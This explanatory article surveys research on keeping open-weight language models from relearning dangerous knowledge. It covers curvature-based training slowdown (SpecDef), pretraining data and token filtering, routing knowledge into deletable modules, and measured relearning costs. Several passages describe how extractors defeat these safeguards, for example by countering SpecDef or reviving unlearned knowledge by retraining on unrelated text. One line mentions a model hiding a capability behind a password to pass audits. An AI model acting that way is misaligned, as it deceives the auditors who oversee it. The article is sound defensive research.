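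### Slowing down gradient training

A learner can try to raise c(θ) by making the model hard to train. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) does this by changing the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly its slope changes as the weights move.

Suppose the loss near its minimum is ½Lw², where w is a weight's distance from its best value and L is the curvature. The slope is Lw, so a training step of size η changes w to (1 − ηL)w. If η is greater than 2/L, the weight overshoots and ends up further from its best value than before. With L = 10,000, the step size has to stay below 0.0002.

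In plain gradient descent, every weight uses the same step size, so one sharply curved direction slows progress in all the others. With a step size of 0.0001, a weight in a direction with curvature 1 gets only 0.01 percent closer to its best value at each step, so halving the distance takes about 6,900 steps.

Rosati and colleagues cite standard results on how many steps are enough to train a model. For ordinary gradient descent, the number grows with L². For the best gradient-only method on a convex loss, it grows with √L. These are upper bounds on the steps needed, so they don't prove that a particular network with high curvature must train slowly.

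The learner can raise the curvature without changing the model's output. For example, a network that multiplies its input by a and then by b gives the same output with a = 100 and b = 0.01 as with both set to 1. But the curvature of the squared error with respect to b is proportional to a², so it is 10,000 times greater in the first case.

The method, SpecDef, applies this idea to the weight matrices of a large network. A matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. SpecDef does the following:

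1. It selects a few layers.
2. It multiplies the largest singular values of each selected layer's matrix by a large number α.
3. It adds a layer next to each one that shrinks the same directions by the same factor.

SpecDef's scaling by α leaves the model's outputs the same apart from rounding. Rosati and colleagues prove that the network's greatest curvature is at least the product of a matrix's largest singular value, two factors from neighbouring parts of the network, and two cosines that measure how well their directions line up. The bound is weak if the directions line up badly, so SpecDef scales several directions in several layers. If α is large enough, any step size that doesn't wreck the model is too small to change it. Processing ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model takes less than 15 seconds.

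The main test used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already undergone unlearning. Without SpecDef, retraining brought its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions above 60 percent in 20 to 120 steps, depending on the step size. With α = 10,000, every run at all five step sizes made the model much worse at predicting text and left its biology accuracy below the 25 percent expected from guessing. Three training methods designed to account for curvature also failed once α was high enough. Before retraining, even a multiplier of a billion changed scores on standard tests by no more than one percentage point.

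SpecDef needed a larger multiplier to block retraining on harmful requests. Some retraining runs still succeeded at α = 10,000, but none did at α = 1,000,000.

The defence also blocks harmless retraining. A clinic trying to adapt the hospital's model to its own records would face the same obstacle as an extractor, so the hospital would lose one of the main benefits of publishing the weights. Rosati and colleagues suggest that later versions might restrict training only on selected kinds of data.

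### What an informed extractor pays

Rosati and colleagues also prove a limit on their own defence. An extractor that understands the defence can restore fast training, and the extra resources it needs grow linearly with the size of the model but only logarithmically with the multiplier α. Squaring α, for example from a thousand to a million, only doubles the extra resources needed.

They applied SpecDef to all layers of a small model with α = 10 million, then measured the memory and time needed to retrain it. Successful retraining took 9.3 gigabytes of memory instead of 1.6, and 7.5 seconds per step instead of 2.7. SpecDef can therefore stop someone who runs standard training software, but an expert needs only modest extra memory and time to overcome it.

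They distinguish a safety setting, where nobody is trying to defeat the defence, from a security setting, where someone is. Their method is useful in the safety setting, for example to prevent a company from removing safeguards by accident. In the security setting, they say, it may deter extractors with little skill or money but would not stop a state developing weapons.

The paper extends this conclusion to any defence that works by maximising the time needed for harmful training, but the theorem covers only changes that leave the model's outputs essentially the same. It does not cover a model that never learned virology, because that model gives different outputs. An extractor who restores normal training speed still has to find material to teach it virology.

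### Never learning the material

Data filtering removes unwanted material before training begins. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a two-stage filter. The first stage flags any document that contains at least two terms from a list, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. The second stage uses a small classifier to decide which flagged documents to remove. The filter used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the model.

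The experiment used several models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and dropped every document the first stage flagged, which was 8.4 percent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4 percent in the final phase. The filtered models knew much less about biological threats and did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. They still resisted retraining after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal activations on harmful material, failed much sooner.

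When O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models on general Wikipedia articles, the models with circuit breaking quickly recovered their knowledge of biological threats, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. The articles had little to do with biology, so they can't have taught the models the answers, which must already have been in the weights. An extractor may therefore need almost no relevant data to revive suppressed knowledge, but has to supply material on the subject to teach a filtered model.

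Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in a prompt. The filtered models could answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Adding circuit breaking helped, but none of the defences stopped an extractor that both retrained the model and supplied the documents. Here too, an extractor that already has the documents has a better outside option, so it gains less from the model.

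The filter also has to be thorough. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect. The model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. The models differed in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but half of a large collection plausibly still covers most of the same facts.

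Filtering training data seems to work better for removing knowledge than for removing a model's willingness to behave badly. O'Brien and colleagues note that removing toxic text didn't reliably make models harder to turn toxic. They suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, while a model can be rude or comply with a harmful request without specialized knowledge.

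Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens from training data, so a model could still learn from the rest of each document. As a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge, they removed medicine while trying to keep biology. In the strictest version, a classifier finds the medical tokens and a placeholder replaces them. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth.

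The 7,000-fold gap measures how little the model knows at release, and an extractor can close it with far less than 7,000 times the usual effort. An extractor needed 13 times as many tokens to raise the model's medical ability to the unfiltered level as it needed for a model treated with the unlearning method RMU.

### Giving the knowledge its own parameters

Filtering depends on labels, and a biology fact can appear in an article labelled as history. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) address this by training the model on all the data but steering the unwanted knowledge into a small set of parameters that they can delete later. They tested the method on Wikipedia with a 254-million-parameter model, reserving one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each layer for biology. As in Wybitul and colleagues' experiment, biology articles updated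 only the reserved parameters, and the model processed some of the other articles (here a tenth) with those parameters switched off. The remaining articles updated the whole model.

After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero. The method tolerates some labelling mistakes because unlabelled material on the restricted subject tends to update the parameters that already handle it. They measured this effect by removing Spanish from a small model trained on English and Spanish stories. When up to 40 percent of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the rest of the network learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 0.5 to 2 percent of that text.

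In the Wikipedia experiment, an extractor needed 350 steps to restore a model trained with the new method to an ordinary model's level in biology. It needed 325 steps when a filter had removed only biology articles, and 350 when the filter had also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. The new method kept more knowledge of those neighbouring subjects than the stricter filter did, but it took 5 or 6 percent more computing power to reach the same general performance. The models were too small for direct tests of dangerous capabilities.

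*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extends the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer for every restricted subject. Text on virology always updates the virology module, but updates the rest of the network only some of the time. The developer can then include or leave out each module. A hospital could give its virologists the full model and publish a version without the virology module. The published file would have to leave the module out entirely, because anyone with the weights could turn a disabled module back on.

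One GRAM training run replaced five runs on differently filtered data. The experiments covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. As the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering. GRAM also resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, but the extractor in that test had only about half a million tokens. In Shilov and colleagues' test, full recovery took 92 million tokens. Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped extractor to recover at least some of the missing capability, as it would with filtered models.

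### Comparing the cost of relearning

Three of these studies compare models that were restricted during training with models that were restricted afterwards.

| Study and subject | Restricted during training | Restricted afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues, biology | 325 to 350 steps | 50 steps |
| Rathi and Radford, medicine | 1.5 times as many tokens (document filtering) or 13 times as many (token removal) | Baseline for comparison |
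| Rosati and colleagues, biology questions | 126 steps | 20 to 66 steps |

The first two rows are the better evidence that a subject is harder to restore if the model never learned it, because the researchers trained the models themselves and set the same goal for each, to match an ordinary model. Rathi and Radford also found that the advantage grew with model size.

The third row is harder to interpret. The model restricted during training is one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, while the others are versions of Llama, a stronger model trained on much more data. The weaker model might take longer to learn the subject even without filtering, and the paper's table has no unfiltered version of it for comparison. The filtered model also started at 41 percent accuracy, while the unlearned ones started at between 20 and 34 percent, so it needed a smaller gain to reach 60 percent.

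The row also covers only one step size. With steps a third as large, the filtered model reached 48 percent after 510 steps, while the unlearned models passed 60 percent in 23 to 70 steps.

The 126 steps and the 10,000 steps that O'Brien and colleagues reported aren't directly comparable, because the two groups used different step sizes and measured success differently. O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, after finding that always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent on the original test. The number of steps a model withstands depends on the extractor's settings and on the test, so a developer can't quote it as a fixed property of the model.

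### Is friction worth having?

Some researchers think it is hopeless to protect a published model against an extractor with reasonable resources, and the record so far supports them. Casper and colleagues report that developers often claim resistance to thousands of examples or more, but the best defences hold for only several hundred steps when outside teams test them. Even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run many more. Their own 10,000-step attacks took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost $136 at an illustrative $4 per GPU-hour.

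They expect data to be the main obstacle. The WMDP documents and test questions, a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous material, cost more than $200,000 to produce. From this they estimate that good training data could cost an extractor tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time. That estimate is uncertain because nobody has established how much data an extractor needs or how good it has to be. It also applies mainly to models that never learned the subject, since suppressing knowledge in a finished model does little to make an extractor buy data.

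Supporters of friction point to people who would never make that effort, such as a curious user or a company that weakens its model's safeguards by accident. The Wikipedia test suggests that filtering protects well against accidents. Deliberate but casual misuse is harder to prevent because only one person has to restore the model. Once that person shares it, everyone else can download it for free. Casper and colleagues note that people have already published thousands of open language models with their safeguards removed. Friction therefore deters casual misuse only if it also deters everyone who would share a restored model, or if the sites that host models find and remove the altered copies.

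The value of friction also depends on whether the harm comes from many extractors or could come from one. If a thousand people would each use a model for a small fraud, deterring 900 of them prevents most of the harm. But one extractor may be enough to cause a catastrophe with a biological weapon, and the people who aren't deterred are likely to be the most skilled and best funded. Someone worried mainly about fraud and someone worried mainly about weapons can agree on all the measurements and still disagree about whether the defence is worth its drawbacks.

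A defence that slows all training can also hinder auditors. Retraining is one of the best ways to check whether a model still contains knowledge that its developer says is gone, but the defence may lead an auditor to conclude that the knowledge is absent when it is only hard to reach. A developer could even hide a capability behind a password and pass the test. With SpecDef, the hospital can avoid this problem by letting auditors retrain the model before it applies the defence and then verify that the published model is the one they tested.
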